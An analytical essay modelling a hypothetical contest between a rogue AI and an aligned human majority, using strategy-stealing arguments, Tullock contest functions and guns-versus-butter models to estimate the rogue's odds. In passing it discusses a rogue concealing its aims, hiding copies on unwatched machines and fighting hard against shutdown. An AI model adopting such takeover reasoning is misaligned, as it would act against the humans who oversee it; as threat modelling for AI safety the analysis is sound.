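# Unequal stakes and unequal costs of fighting between a rogue AI and an aligned majority

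## The contest and the claim that commitment can make up for resources

Researchers in AI safety sometimes imagine a conflict between a rogue AI and a much larger aligned majority. A rogue AI is an AI system, or a group of copies acting as one, that pursues goals its developers and users do not share and commands resources of its own. The aligned majority is humans together with the AI systems that act on their behalf. The majority holds most of the world's compute, energy, money and equipment, so on resources alone it should win easily. But the rogue may be able to put nearly everything it has into the conflict, while the majority will put in only part of what it has because it must also feed, house and protect people. It is an open question how much of the gap in resources this difference can close.

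The contest is hypothetical, and the percentages below are illustrations rather than estimates. Humans with aligned AIs would be many governments, companies and individuals who disagree about most things, and there is no common unit for comparing a data centre with an army. Treating the majority as a single side and giving the rogue AI a definite resource share s (the fraction of all usable resources that it controls) makes the arithmetic possible.

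### Copying the rogue's strategy

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gave a reason to expect that the majority would keep its lead. If unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%, Christiano writes, one might hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources will end up serving things humans like, in expectation. The humans can be treated as 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI. If every group acquires influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each of the hundred players ends up with a hundredth of the influence.

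This argument depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, where "stealing" means copying. Under this assumption, whatever an unaligned AI might do to shape the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could do something equivalent and gain about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later what to use it for, as with money.

Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* proves the symmetry argument for a model in which n players each choose an action and the rules of the game then divide one unit of "shares" among them. The game is symmetric, so if two players swap actions, they also swap shares. Taylor proves that a majority with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the shares in expectation, provided it knows how the other players choose their actions. The majority splits into k − 1 groups, each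 as large as the minority, and each group independently draws its actions from the same probability distribution that the minority uses. The minority is then one of k interchangeable groups and can expect at most 1/k of the shares. Christiano's case is k = 100. The groups don't need to coordinate with one another, which is useful because a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

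Taylor's result is a lower bound on what a coalition can get. She also constructs a game that pays only the players who match the majority's action, in which a majority coalition can take almost everything. But a commenter on her post pointed to games in which a coalition of nearly two thirds of the players gets no more than half, so the bound cannot be raised in general.

How far the theorem applies to a real conflict depends on whether the majority can copy its opponent's strategy. Taylor concedes that the best way to gain resources depends on one's circumstances, so an "action" has to mean something like a method for turning those circumstances into resources, and she leaves open how anyone would copy such a method. In the discussion under Christiano's essay, Wei Dai raised the related doubt that humans may be unable to understand a subtle strategy and therefore unable to steal it. Christiano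 answered that the humans' AI would value resources using everything the unaligned AIs know about which ones will help. That answer assumes that alignment has largely succeeded. He also explained that he meant the strategy-stealing assumption as a premise one might adopt for the sake of argument, which is weaker than a forecast.

A less obvious but more important condition here is that the players in Taylor's game have no use for their resources except to win shares. They have no other needs, such as food, to spend them on.

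Christiano's essay lists ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail, including the physical fragility of humans. The eleventh, "other preferences", is that humans want many things besides long-run influence and will spend resources on them. If the AI spends everything it has on influence while humans spend a tenth of what they have, the AI may end up with about 10% of the influence despite starting with 1% of the resources. Humans can still use every strategy the AI can, but they use it at a tenth of the possible scale. Christiano considered this a one-time advantage that doesn't change the basic dynamics of strategy-stealing, but a tenfold gain is large, and the AI needs no superiority in intelligence or weapons to get it.

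Joe Carlsmith widened this worry in a 2025 talk, asking whether good values can compete in the long run with "locust-like" ones that pursue growth and power for their own sake, even in a world that has solved the technical problem of alignment. Anyone who values beauty or preventing suffering will want to devote some resources to them that a locust-like competitor would put into growth and power.

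### A formula for the contest

Christiano's 10% figure comes from mental arithmetic. Checking it, and finding out when it fails, requires a rule for how the resources each side commits determine the outcome. Some formal work on AI conflict has no such rule. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) lets an AI confront humans at a one-time cost and assumes, as an acknowledged simplification, that the attempt always succeeds. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) has humans and an AI bargain over one unit of resources. If bargaining fails, each side bears a separate cost, set as a given fraction of what it would otherwise have. But it is uncertain whether an AI with 1% of the world's resources would succeed, and its chances ought to depend on how much each side commits.

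Economists use contest success functions for this purpose. The commonest is the ratio form, which Gordon Tullock introduced to study rent-seeking, such as lobbying for a government favour. Jack Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, treated it as a general description of conflict, applicable to battles, strikes, lawsuits and even quarrels between siblings. If A is the effort of the rogue AI and H the effort of the aligned majority, the rogue's success p is

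p = A^m / (A^m + H^m)

or, in terms of odds,

p / (1 − p) = (A / H)^m

Each side's chance of winning depends only on the ratio of the two sides' efforts. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007) observe in *Economics of Conflict* that multiplying both sides' arms by the same number leaves these chances unchanged, so the unit of effort can be dollars, chips or fractions of the world's resources.

Hirshleifer allows p to be read as either the probability that the rogue wins outright or the share of the prize it ends up with, and Christiano's "in expectation" covers both readings. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that the two are equivalent for a risk-neutral contestant, one who is indifferent between half the prize for certain and a coin toss for all of it, but they add that the actual outcomes can be very different. For humans, a p of 9% could mean giving up 9% of the future or running roughly a one-in-eleven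 risk of losing all of it.

The exponent m, which Hirshleifer calls the decisiveness of the contest in his later *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), determines how much a lead in effort raises a side's chance of winning. A side that puts in twice its opponent's effort wins with probability 59% if m is 0.5, 67% if m is 1 and 89% if m is 3. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, describe m as a measure of noise. In their account, each side's performance depends on its effort and on luck, and the better performance wins. The contest approaches a lottery as m falls towards zero, and the side with the larger effort becomes certain to win as m grows without limit.

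Decisiveness also affects how much a weak side gains from its first efforts. When m is 1 or less, each extra unit of effort raises the chance of winning by less than the unit before. When m is above 1, the returns to effort increase until the chance of winning reaches (m − 1)/(2m), which is one third at m = 3. A rogue starting with a hundredth of the resources would be far below that point, and a moderate increase in effort would barely raise its chance of winning.

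Nobody knows what m would be in a conflict between a rogue AI and an aligned majority. No such conflict has taken place, and in 2007 Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates for any technology of conflict. The natural starting value is m = 1, because it reproduces the proportional outcome in Christiano's argument, where a rogue with 1% of the resources gets 1% of the prize if both sides commit the same fraction of their resources. At other values, the result depends on whether the majority acts as one side. Hirshleifer's version of the formula for many contestants gives each of a hundred equal players a hundredth of the prize, whatever m is. If 99 of them pool their effort against the last one, their odds become 99^m to 1. Modelling the majority as a single side therefore raises its odds above 99 to 1 in decisive contests, where m is above 1, and lowers them in noisy ones, where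 m is below 1.

The formula also assumes that a unit of effort does as much for one side as for the other. Jia and colleagues present a version that drops this assumption by giving each side's term its own multiplier. If the rogue's multiplier were five times the majority's, its odds would be five times as good as with equal multipliers. Setting the multipliers equal reflects the strategy-stealing assumption, since two sides that can use the same strategies should get the same result from the same effort. This makes it possible to study commitment by itself, but the arithmetic below doesn't allow for a rogue that is better at fighting.

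A known weakness of the ratio form is that a side that makes no effort loses everything to an opponent that makes any. Hirshleifer thought this reasonable under idealised conditions, with an undifferentiated battlefield and full information, but less so where the weaker side has refuges, information is poor or the victor tires. For those cases he proposed a function of the difference between the efforts. In one of his parameter settings, a side that makes no effort against an opponent's 100 units still keeps 1.8%. A rogue AI that hides copies of itself on unwatched machines looks more like those cases, so the ratio form may understate what a very weak rogue can hold on to. With the difference form, though, doubling both efforts changes the odds, so one can no longer reason from shares of the world's resources alone.

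So far A and H have been taken as given. To predict them, theorists look for an equilibrium, a pair of efforts such that neither side could do better by changing only its own. In the simplest example from Garfinkel and Skaperdas, two identical sides contest a prize, and each one's payoff is its chance of winning times the prize, minus what it spends. If the prize is worth 100 and m is 1, each side spends 25 in equilibrium. Spending slightly more would raise a side's expected winnings by less than the extra spending, and spending slightly less would lower them by more than it saved. Each side then expects a net 25, half of what it would get from an equal split without arming. That split is not an equilibrium, because when neither side spends anything, either one can raise its chance of winning from one half to certainty with the smallest effort.

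### From resource shares to odds

A side's effort is the resources it holds multiplied by its commitment, the fraction of them that it puts into the conflict. Write a for the rogue's commitment and h for the majority's. With total resources set to 1, the rogue's effort is A = a × s and the majority's is H = h × (1 − s). Putting these into the ratio form gives

rogue's odds = [ s/(1 − s) × a/h ]^m

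The first factor is the resource ratio, which is 1 to 99 in Christiano's example. The second is the commitment ratio, the rogue's commitment divided by the majority's. The two multiply, so if the rogue commits ten times as large a fraction of its resources as the majority, it does exactly as well as it would with equal commitment and ten times the resource ratio.

Christiano's estimate of "about 10%" is sound. The AI holds 0.01 of the world's resources and spends all of it, while humans hold 0.99 and spend a tenth of that, or 0.099. With m = 1, the AI's share is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.099), or 9.2%. His figure is closer to the odds, which are 0.101 to 1.

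It is sound at m = 1, that is. For a rogue with 1% of all resources, the formula gives these values of p:

| Commitment ratio | Majority's commitment if the rogue spends everything | p at m = 0.5 | p at m = 1 | p at m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 10% | 24.1% | 9.2% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 2% | 41.5% | 33.6% | 20.3% |
| 99 | about 1% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

At m = 2, a rogue that commits ten times as large a fraction of its resources as the majority does gets only 1%, which is what it would get at m = 1 if both sides committed the same fraction. In a noisier contest, with m = 0.5, it gets almost a quarter. Christiano's tenfold gain therefore depends on the value of m, which he had no reason to mention.

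The commitment ratio a rogue needs for even odds, however, does not depend on m. The odds are 1 to 1 exactly when the term in brackets equals 1, whatever the value of m, which happens when the commitment ratio equals the majority's resource advantage, (1 − s)/s. A rogue with 1% of resources needs a commitment ratio of 99. With 10% it needs 9, and with 20% it needs 4.

The rogue cannot commit more than everything it has, so its commitment a is at most 1 and the commitment ratio is at most 1/h, where h is the majority's commitment. If the majority spends a tenth of its resources on the conflict, the ratio cannot exceed 10, and a rogue with 1% of all resources has at most a 9.2% chance of winning at m = 1. That rogue needs a ratio of 99 for even odds, which is possible only if the majority spends barely 1% of its resources on the conflict. Against a majority that spends a tenth, a fully committed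 rogue reaches even odds only when it holds one eleventh of all resources, about 9.1%.

The majority's commitment sets the ceiling. If humans raise their commitment from a tenth to a fifth, the best the rogue can do at m = 1 falls from 9.2% to 4.8%. The rogue can't respond in kind because it has already committed everything. It can still acquire more resources, and its resource share has no comparable limit. People might even help it do so. Christiano, replying to Wei Dai, said he worried in particular that people might hand over what they own to an unaligned AI because it seemed sensible at the time. In the formula, such a gift both adds to the rogue's share and takes the same amount from the majority's.

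Christiano stipulates that the humans commit a tenth of their resources and the AI commits all of its own, and changing these figures changes the answer by an order of magnitude. What would lead a side to commit a tenth of its resources to a conflict rather than a hundredth or a half? Could a rogue AI commit close to 100% when it has to keep itself running while it fights?

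## Stakes: what each side gains by winning and loses by losing

How much a side commits to a conflict depends partly on its stake, which is the difference in value to that side between winning and losing, measured in the resources it would give up to win. Konrad (2007), in *Strategy in Contests*, gives the winner one prize and the loser another. Each contestant gets at least the value of the loser's prize whatever happens, so its effort affects only its chance of getting the extra value of the winner's prize. A side that would gain 30 units by winning and lose 70 by losing therefore fights as hard as a side that would gain 100 by winning and lose nothing.

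### The fixed-prize contest

The simplest model with stakes in it is a contest over a fixed prize, which fighting neither enlarges nor destroys. Side i chooses an effort x_i, wins with probability p_i and receives on average

p_i V_i − c_i x_i

V_i is the value that side i places on winning rather than losing, and c_i is its unit cost, the value it gives up for each unit of effort. As before, A is the rogue's effort and H is the majority's. At m = 1 the rogue wins with probability A/(A + H), so it receives

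V_A × A/(A + H) − c_A × A

A small increase in A raises the rogue's chance of winning at a rate of H/(A + H)² per unit. At the rogue's best effort, this increase is worth exactly what the extra unit costs it, c_A. The same holds for the majority with the roles reversed:

V_A × H/(A + H)² = c_A

V_H × A/(A + H)² = c_H

Dividing the upper equation by the lower one removes the squared term and leaves

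A/H = (V_A/c_A) / (V_H/c_H)

In equilibrium, then, the two efforts stand in the ratio of V/c. Substituting this into the formula for the rogue's chance of winning gives

p = (V_A/c_A) / (V_A/c_A + V_H/c_H)

*The theory of contests*, a survey of this literature, derives the corresponding result for any number of contestants. V/c is the stake in units of resources, the most a side could spend to turn certain defeat into certain victory and still break even.

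Only the ratio V/c appears in the result, so doubling the stake V has the same effect as halving the unit cost c. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) make the same point about a different contest in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, where a contestant with a high valuation may just be one who finds effort easy. Someone who watched a rogue AI fight hard couldn't tell from its effort alone whether it wanted the prize badly or had little else to do with its resources.

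More effective effort can also make up for a low stake. In *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking*, Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2013) distinguish a contestant's motivation (how much it values the prize) from its strength (how much its effort raises its chances). They review earlier work in which greater strength can compensate for an opponent's greater motivation. In the formula above, a majority with a tenth of the rogue's stake would have even odds if each unit of its effort were ten times as effective.

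The resource share s does not appear in the result. Two rogues with the same stake and unit cost have the same chance of winning even if one holds 10% of the world's resources and the other 40%. This requires both to have enough resources for their equilibrium effort, which is a very important condition.

For example, suppose there are 100 units of usable resources and both unit costs are 1. The rogue's stake is 100, because it values all the world's resources equally and would have none of them if it lost, while the majority's stake is 10. In equilibrium the rogue spends 8.26 units and the majority 0.83, and the majority wins one time in 11. If the majority's stake rises to 20, the rogue spends 13.9 units and the majority 2.78, and the majority wins one time in 6. The rogue spends more even though its stake hasn't changed, because the contest is closer and a little extra effort now raises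 its chances of winning more.

Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, proves that these responses are general. When the underdog (here the side with the lower stake) comes to value the prize more, both sides increase their efforts. When the favourite comes to value it more, it increases its effort but the underdog reduces its own. If the rogue's stake in the example goes from 100 to 200 while the majority's stays at 10, the rogue's effort rises to 9.07, the majority's falls from 0.83 to 0.45, and the majority's chance of winning drops to one in 21. A rogue that seems to want victory badly can discourage a majority that cares only moderately, because the majority's effort now improves its chances less.

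### More decisive contests

Thomas (2021), in *Notes on Tullock Lottery Contests with Direct and Covert Discrimination*, shows that decisiveness, m, changes how much effort the two sides make but not the ratio of their efforts, which equals the ratio of their stakes. The rogue's odds of winning are therefore the ratio of its stake to the majority's, raised to the power m. If the rogue's stake is 100 and the majority's is 10, the rogue wins 91% of the time at m = 1 and 76% at m = 0.5.

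This works only while the underdog, here the majority, finds it worthwhile to fight. When one stake is ten times the other, Thomas's condition fails once m exceeds about 1.08. Above that, the majority would expect to spend more than its chance of winning was worth, so it would do better to spend nothing. But if the majority spent nothing, the rogue could cut its own effort almost to zero, and then the majority would want to fight. No fixed pair of efforts is an equilibrium, so at least one side has to choose its effort at random.

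The extreme case, with m infinitely large, is the all-pay auction, where the higher effort always wins and both sides lose what they spent. Baye and colleagues restate the equilibrium from Hillman and Riley (1989), *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, and earlier work by Hillman. With stakes of 100 for the rogue and 10 for the majority, the majority never spends more than 10, because that is all it would gain by winning. The rogue can therefore guarantee a win by spending slightly more than 10, for a net gain of almost 90. In equilibrium, it picks an effort at random between 0 and 10, with every amount equally likely. It spends less this way but sometimes loses, so its average net gain is 90. The majority spends nothing 90% of the time and otherwise picks from the same range. It wins 5% of the time, compared with 9% at m = 1.

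Hillman and Riley argued that few groups take part in political lobbying, and that they spend little relative to what they could win, because unequal valuations keep out the contenders with low valuations. This also benefits the favourite. Mealem and Nitzan's formulas in *Contest effort* imply that the two sides in the example together spend an average of 5.5 units under the all-pay rule and 9.1 at m = 1. They credit Hanming Fang with showing that the all-pay rule produces less total effort whenever one stake is more than about 2.4 times the other.

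Under the difference form, where the outcome depends on the gap between the efforts, the side with the lower stake may give up altogether. In an example from Hirshleifer, the stakes are 400 and 100. The side with the higher stake spends 65.8 units and the other spends nothing, yet keeps a 6.7% share, worth 6.7 units to it. In the ratio form at m = 1, the side with the lower stake would spend 16 units for a 20% share, a net gain of only 4. A majority with a low stake might therefore do better to submit if the winner would leave it something, though a rogue AI might leave it nothing.

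### When the rogue runs out of resources

In all these examples, the rogue can spend as much as it likes. A rogue with 1% of the world's resources has only 1 unit. If its stake is 100 and the majority's is 10, it would want to spend 8.26 units, but it can spend at most 1.

The majority then chooses its best reply to an effort of A = 1. Solving its equation from the fixed-prize contest for H, with a unit cost of 1, gives

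H = √(A × V_H) − A

and the rogue's chance of winning is √(A/V_H). The results for a rogue with 1 unit, at m = 1, are as follows.

| Majority's stake | Majority's effort | Majority's commitment | Rogue's chance of winning | Rogue goes all-in if its stake is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0% | 50% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.2% | 32% | 4.6 |
| 25 | 4.0 | 4.0% | 20% | 6.3 |
| 100 | 9.0 | 9.1% | 10% | 11.1 |

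In the row where the majority's stake is 10, the rogue's chance of winning is 32%. It was 91% when the rogue had a stake of 100 and no limit on its spending. So resources do matter a great deal when they limit how much a side can spend.

The last column gives the stake at which the rogue would spend its whole unit. Raising its stake above that level has no effect. Against a majority with a stake of 100, a rogue with a stake of 12 has the same chance of winning as one with a stake of a million, because each has only 1 unit to spend. Quadrupling the majority's stake still halves the rogue's chance of winning.

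The limit also means that caring more is no longer equivalent to fighting better. A poor rogue that doubles its stake is no more likely to win. If it instead becomes twice as effective, its 1 unit has the effect of 2, and its chance of winning against a majority with a stake of 100 rises from 10% to 14%.

Suppose both sides have a stake of 100. With enough resources, each would spend 25. The rogue has only 1 unit and spends all of it, while the majority spends 9 of its 99, or 9.1%. The rogue spends 11 times as large a share of its resources as the majority does, entirely because it has so much less to spend. So one can't infer from a rogue's all-in effort that it has more at stake than its opponents. Christiano assumed humans would spend a tenth of their resources, which is about what a majority would choose if it stood to lose everything it had to a rogue with 1% of the resources, in a contest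 at m = 1.

Under the all-pay rule, a rogue with 1 unit would be much worse off. The majority could guarantee a win by spending slightly more than 1 unit, which would be worthwhile for any stake above that amount.

### Whether a rogue AI has more at stake

There are three plausible reasons to think a rogue AI would have more at stake than humans and should therefore fight harder, but they support that conclusion less well than they seem to. The first is that the rogue faces shutdown if it loses. The second is that its goals may be unbounded, so it could always use more resources. The third is that humans value each additional unit of something less than the one before. People sometimes explain wars that the stronger side lost in a similar way, by saying that the weaker side had more to lose.

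If a rogue AI values each of the 100 units equally and losing means shutdown, it gets 100 by winning and 0 by losing, so its stake is 100. If humans would instead let it keep running on 1 unit after a defeat, its stake is 99. The threat of shutdown therefore accounts for only a hundredth of this rogue's stake, and the rest comes from the resources it hopes to take. For a rogue that has no use for more than 1 unit, the threat of shutdown is the entire stake, and a guarantee of that unit would leave it with no reason to fight. The more resources a rogue wants, the smaller the share of its stake that comes from its own survival.

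If the rogue expects to be shut down whether or not it fights, its cost of fighting also falls, because resources it is about to lose anyway are worth almost nothing to it in any other use. Its unit cost c is then close to zero, so V/c is very large even if it places only a modest value on winning. This is a better reason to expect hard fighting than the size of the prize, though it concerns cost rather than stakes.

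A rogue AI with unbounded goals doesn't necessarily have an unbounded stake in winning. If each unit of resources produces the same amount of whatever the rogue wants, winning 100 units is worth 100 times as much to it as the one unit it might spend fighting, so its stake is 100 units. Measuring its satisfaction on a scale a million times larger would multiply both V and c by a million and leave V/c unchanged. *The theory of contests* relies on the same fact, that rescaling one side's payoffs does not change the equilibrium. The rogue's stake is very large only if the prize is very large compared with the resources available today, as it would be if the winner also gained control of resources in space. Humans would also gain access to those resources if they won, and people who care about the long-run future might value them just as highly.

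The premise about humans has some support in contest theory. Economists usually find that a larger prize attracts more effort, but *Rent-seeking incentives in share contests* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2018) shows that it can reduce effort when contestants divide the prize and the value of a further unit falls fast enough as a contestant's share grows. The paper's main application is lobbying for public money, where groups may fight harder after budget cuts than when money is plentiful. Attitudes to risk can work in the same direction. *The Contest Winner* (Sahm, 2010) finds that a contestant with little skill but also little aversion to risk may be more likely to win than their opponent.

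But if people fight harder over scarce resources, they should fight hardest of all when they might lose everything. Suppose, for illustration, that the majority values resources by their square root, so that four times as much is worth only twice as much. With 99 units in hand, one more or one fewer is worth about 0.05 to it. The difference between holding all 100 and holding none is worth 10. Dividing 10 by 0.05 gives a stake of about 200 units, twice the stake of a side that values every unit equally. (This treats the unit cost as constant, which is reasonable while the majority spends only a small part of what it has.)

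The result reverses if defeat would leave humans with what they already own. Suppose the majority keeps 100 units whatever happens and the contest is over 9,900 more. Winning is then worth 90 on the square-root scale, and one unit is still worth 0.05, so the majority's stake is 1,800 units. A rogue that values every unit equally would have a stake of 9,900. The premise that diminishing value makes humans fight less therefore holds if the rogue would take the stars and leave the Earth alone, but not if it would take everything.

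If humans would not survive defeat, the majority's stake could be several times as large as all the resources in the model, because the 100 units don't include their lives or their children's. Fear of shutdown would then give the rogue no special motive, since humans would face the equivalent.

The phrase "more at stake" can also mislead, because a side's stake is the amount of its own resources that it would trade for victory. A billionaire who would pay a million dollars for a painting has a higher stake in an auction than a schoolteacher who would pay a thousand, even if the schoolteacher would enjoy the painting far more. In the same way, a rogue with a stake of 100 would give up more resources to win than a majority with a stake of 10, but it wouldn't necessarily get more satisfaction from victory or suffer more from defeat. The model has no common scale for comparing satisfaction or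 suffering between the two sides.

The conclusion that the rogue fights harder holds only up to the limit of its resources. Against a majority with a stake of 100, a rogue with 1% of the world's resources would spend everything it has at a stake of about 11. Raising its stake to 100 or 10,000 wouldn't make it spend any more. The majority still has resources to spare, so its stake affects the outcome much more.

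The majority's spending, however, depends on the stake it believes it has. Suppose people would lose 100 units or more if a rogue won, but think they would lose only 4. They will spend 1 unit to prevent it, and a rogue with 1% of the world's resources will have even odds. If they came to believe they would lose 100, the rogue's chance would fall to 10%. In the standard models, each side knows how much the other values the prize, but a rogue AI would have good reason to hide its aims for as long as it could.

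A majority that fully understands the danger may still act as if its stake were small, because its members decide separately. *The theory of contests* includes a model of conflict between groups in which each member chooses how much to contribute and counts only its own benefit. If unit costs are constant, the group's total effort does not depend on how many members it has. Suppose 25 governments would each lose 4 units if the rogue won. A single government with all 100 units at stake would spend 9 units against a rogue that spends 1. Acting separately, the 25 governments spend 1 unit between them, because each would rather the others contributed. The result is less severe if a government's unit cost rises as it spends more, since dividing the spending among many governments keeps each one's unit cost lower. A rogue made up of copies that act as one does not have this problem.

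## Opportunity cost: what each side gives up by arming

In the fixed-prize contest, each side's unit cost of effort c was given, with no explanation of why one side's might be lower than the other's. Economists explain such differences by opportunity cost, the value of what a side's resources would have produced outside the conflict. Electricity that runs a weapons factory can't also heat homes. A rogue AI with few productive uses for its resources would give up little by arming.

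### Guns versus butter

The standard model of this choice is guns versus butter. Guns are anything a side can use in the conflict, and butter is everything else it could produce. Trygve Haavelmo published an early version in 1954, but other economists almost completely ignored it until Hirshleifer and a few others took up the subject in the late 1980s.

In the version that Garfinkel and Skaperdas set out, the rogue has R_A units of resources and turns A of them into guns, one gun per unit. Each remaining unit produces b_A units of butter, so b_A is the rogue's productivity. The majority has R_H units, makes H guns and has productivity b_H. Together they produce

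B = b_A (R_A − A) + b_H (R_H − H)

The winner of the conflict takes all the butter, B, including whatever the loser produced. The rogue therefore expects to receive p × B, where p is its chance of winning. This only makes sense if both sides want the same butter. A rogue AI has no use for food, so B is best thought of as electricity, chips, money and other things that either side could use.

An extra gun raises the rogue's chance of winning but reduces total output by b_A. The rogue does best if it keeps arming until the gain equals the loss:

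(rise in p from one more gun) × B = p × b_A

The left side is the gain, a slightly better chance of taking the whole output. The right side is the lost butter multiplied by p, because the rogue would have had that butter only if it won, and a side that is going to lose has no reason to care how much it produced beforehand.

In the ratio form, one more gun raises p by m × p(1 − p)/A. Putting this into the condition and cancelling p gives the first equation below, and the same steps for the majority give the second:

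b_A × A = m × (1 − p) × B

b_H × H = m × p × B

The quantity on the left of each equation is the butter that one side gives up by arming. In equilibrium, it equals m times what the opponent expects to win. Adding the equations shows that the two sides together give up m × B. At m = 1 they give up half of everything they could have produced, and at m = 3 three quarters.

If the two sides are equally productive, the equations require them to make the same number of guns. With both productivities set to 1, that number is

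A = H = m/(m + 1) × (R_A + R_H)/2

or m/(m + 1) of the average resource. Suppose each side has 50 units and m is 1. Each then spends 25 on guns, they produce 50 units of butter between them, and each expects to get 25.

Two sides contesting a fixed prize of 100 would also put 25 each into guns. The amounts match because two differences between the models cancel out. In the guns-versus-butter model, the prize is only half as large, because arming has used up the rest. But each side also gives up half as much per gun on average, since the lost butter matters only to the winner and each side wins half the time.

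The two models differ more when the contest is decisive. In the fixed-prize contest, a side with a low stake may prefer to drop out and keep its resources. In the guns-and-butter model, a side with no guns loses everything it produces, so it is always better off making some.

### The paradox of power

In the formula for equal productivity, each side's spending on guns depends only on the average of the two sides' resources, so how those resources are divided doesn't matter as long as neither side runs out. Suppose the rogue has 30 of 100 units, the majority has 70 and m is 1. Each still spends 25 on guns, which is 83% of the rogue's resources and 36% of the majority's. The commitment ratio is 2.33, which exactly offsets the majority's resource advantage, so each side wins half the time.

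An example shows why the rogue commits a much larger share of its resources to guns. If both sides committed half of what they had, the rogue would have 15 guns and the majority 35, the rogue would win 30% of the time, and together they would produce 50 units of butter. One more gun would then raise the rogue's expected winnings by about 0.7 units through its better chance of victory and lower them by 0.3 through the butter given up. For the majority, the gain would be 0.3 and the loss 0.7. The rogue would therefore do better with more guns and the majority with fewer, until they had the same number.

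A gun uses up one unit of butter whichever side makes it. But the majority has a 70% chance of winning, so it is more likely to be the side that would have consumed that butter. In this sense, the poorer side gives up less by arming.

Hirshleifer (1991) named the effect in *The Paradox of Power*. He observed that poorer or smaller combatants often improve their position relative to richer ones, though one might expect the strong to grow stronger and the weak weaker. He used this to explain why political struggles redistribute income from rich to poor. He distinguished a strong form of the paradox, in which both sides end up with equal shares, from a weak form, in which the gap between them narrows but doesn't close.

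The rogue improves its position only relative to the majority. In the example, it could have produced 30 units by itself without conflict, but it expects to end up with 25, while the majority falls from 70 to 25. Hirshleifer also found that the richer side gains relative to the poorer one when conflict is decisive enough. One reason is that a higher m in the formula requires more guns from both sides, and the poorer side runs out of resources sooner.

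### When one side is less productive

If productivity differs, dividing the equations for the two sides gives

A/H = (b_H/b_A)^(1/(m + 1))

The less productive side makes more guns and is more likely to win. Suppose the rogue and the majority have 50 units of resources each, but the majority is four times as productive at making butter. At m = 1, the rogue makes 41.7 guns and the majority makes 20.8, so the rogue has twice as many guns and a two-in-three chance of winning. Together they produce 125 units of butter, of which the rogue expects to get 83 and the majority 42. Without any conflict, the rogue would have produced 50 and the majority 200.

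This result is discouraging for a majority that hopes growth will make it safe. If the two sides were equally productive, they would produce 50 units in total and expect 25 each. Making the majority four times as productive adds 75 units to the total, and the rogue can expect to take 58 of them. The rogue also increases its arms from 25 to 41.7 because there is more butter to capture, while the majority cuts its own because it must give up more butter for each gun.

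The majority in this example is still better off for being more productive. But *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2026) cites work by Gonzalez in which a superior technology puts its owner at such a disadvantage in conflict that the owner would refuse it even as a gift. It mentions the water mill, which the Roman world had by the first century AD but which came into general use only in the eleventh. This is weak evidence, since a technology can spread slowly for many reasons.

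The historical case for the main result is also only suggestive. In *Restraining the Genuine Homo Economicus* (2003), Skaperdas points out that knights, lords and other specialists in violence seem to have lived better than the peasants who produced the food, and that many long-distance traders, such as the Vikings and the Venetians, were warriors first and merchants second. These cases fit the model, but a warrior who was also an excellent farmer could have become rich by conquest too. Skaperdas himself calls the inverse relationship between productivity and power a tendency with exceptions.

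Low productivity raises a side's chance of winning less than a high stake does. At m = 1, a side with four times its opponent's stake in a fixed prize wins 80% of the time, but a side that is a quarter as productive as its opponent wins only 67% of the time. As the less productive side's chance of winning rises, it becomes more likely to be the side that would have consumed the butter it didn't produce, so it gives up more expected consumption with each further gun.

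Unlike a fixed prize, this one also changes in size, because production adds to it and every gun that either side makes shrinks it. *Production Conflict Models* draws this distinction by noting that another productive agent makes the prize larger, while another contestant for a fixed prize is only another fighter.

### How large the rogue must be

None of this applies to a rogue that runs out of resources before it has made as many guns as it should. With 100 units in total, equal productivity and m = 1, each side should make 25 guns. A rogue with 1% of all resources has only one unit, so it would put everything into guns and still fall far short of 25. The majority's larger resources would then give the majority the advantage.

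Garfinkel and Skaperdas work out when neither side puts all its resources into arms. If the two sides are equally productive, this requires the poorer side to have more than m/(m + 2) of the richer side's resources. At m = 1 this is a third, so the rogue must hold more than a quarter of all resources. If the richer side is four times as productive, the threshold rises to 80% of the richer side's resources, or about 44% of the total, because the larger output makes the poorer side want more guns.

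The table shows how the results depend on decisiveness. The second and third columns describe a side that is a quarter as productive as its opponent, when neither side runs out of resources. The last two columns show the resources the poorer side needs, as a percentage of the richer side's.

| m | Guns per opposing gun | Chance of winning | Needed if equally productive | Needed if the richer side is four times as productive |
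|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 61% | 20% | 59% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 67% | 33% | 80% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 74% | 60% | 97% |

A less productive rogue does better in a more decisive contest, but only if it is already almost as rich as the majority, so the large effects in the third column can't occur with a rogue as small as the one in Christiano's example.

A rogue with 1% of resources falls within the model's limits only under extreme assumptions. If it is as productive as the majority, m has to be below about 0.02, which is so low that doubling one's effort raises an even chance of winning by less than half a percentage point. Alternatively, at m = 1, the rogue would have to be more than 81 times as productive as the majority to have a better use for its last unit of resources than making guns. At 81 times, however, it would make one gun for every nine the majority made, and would win only one time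 in ten.

The limits become stricter still if the winner can reuse what both sides spent on fighting. *War Over an Internal Prize. Conditions for Peace*, a set of lecture notes based on a 2010 model by Beviá and Corchón, treats all the resources that remain after a war as the prize and sets m = 1. If the winner recovers none of either side's spending, the two sides arm equally as long as the richer has less than three times the resources of the poorer, the same limit as before. If the winner recovers a quarter of the spending, the limit falls to twice. If the winner recovers half or more, the poorer side puts all its resources into arming, however small the difference. A conflict involving AI might well be of this kind, because chips and power stations that survived it would be useful to the winner.

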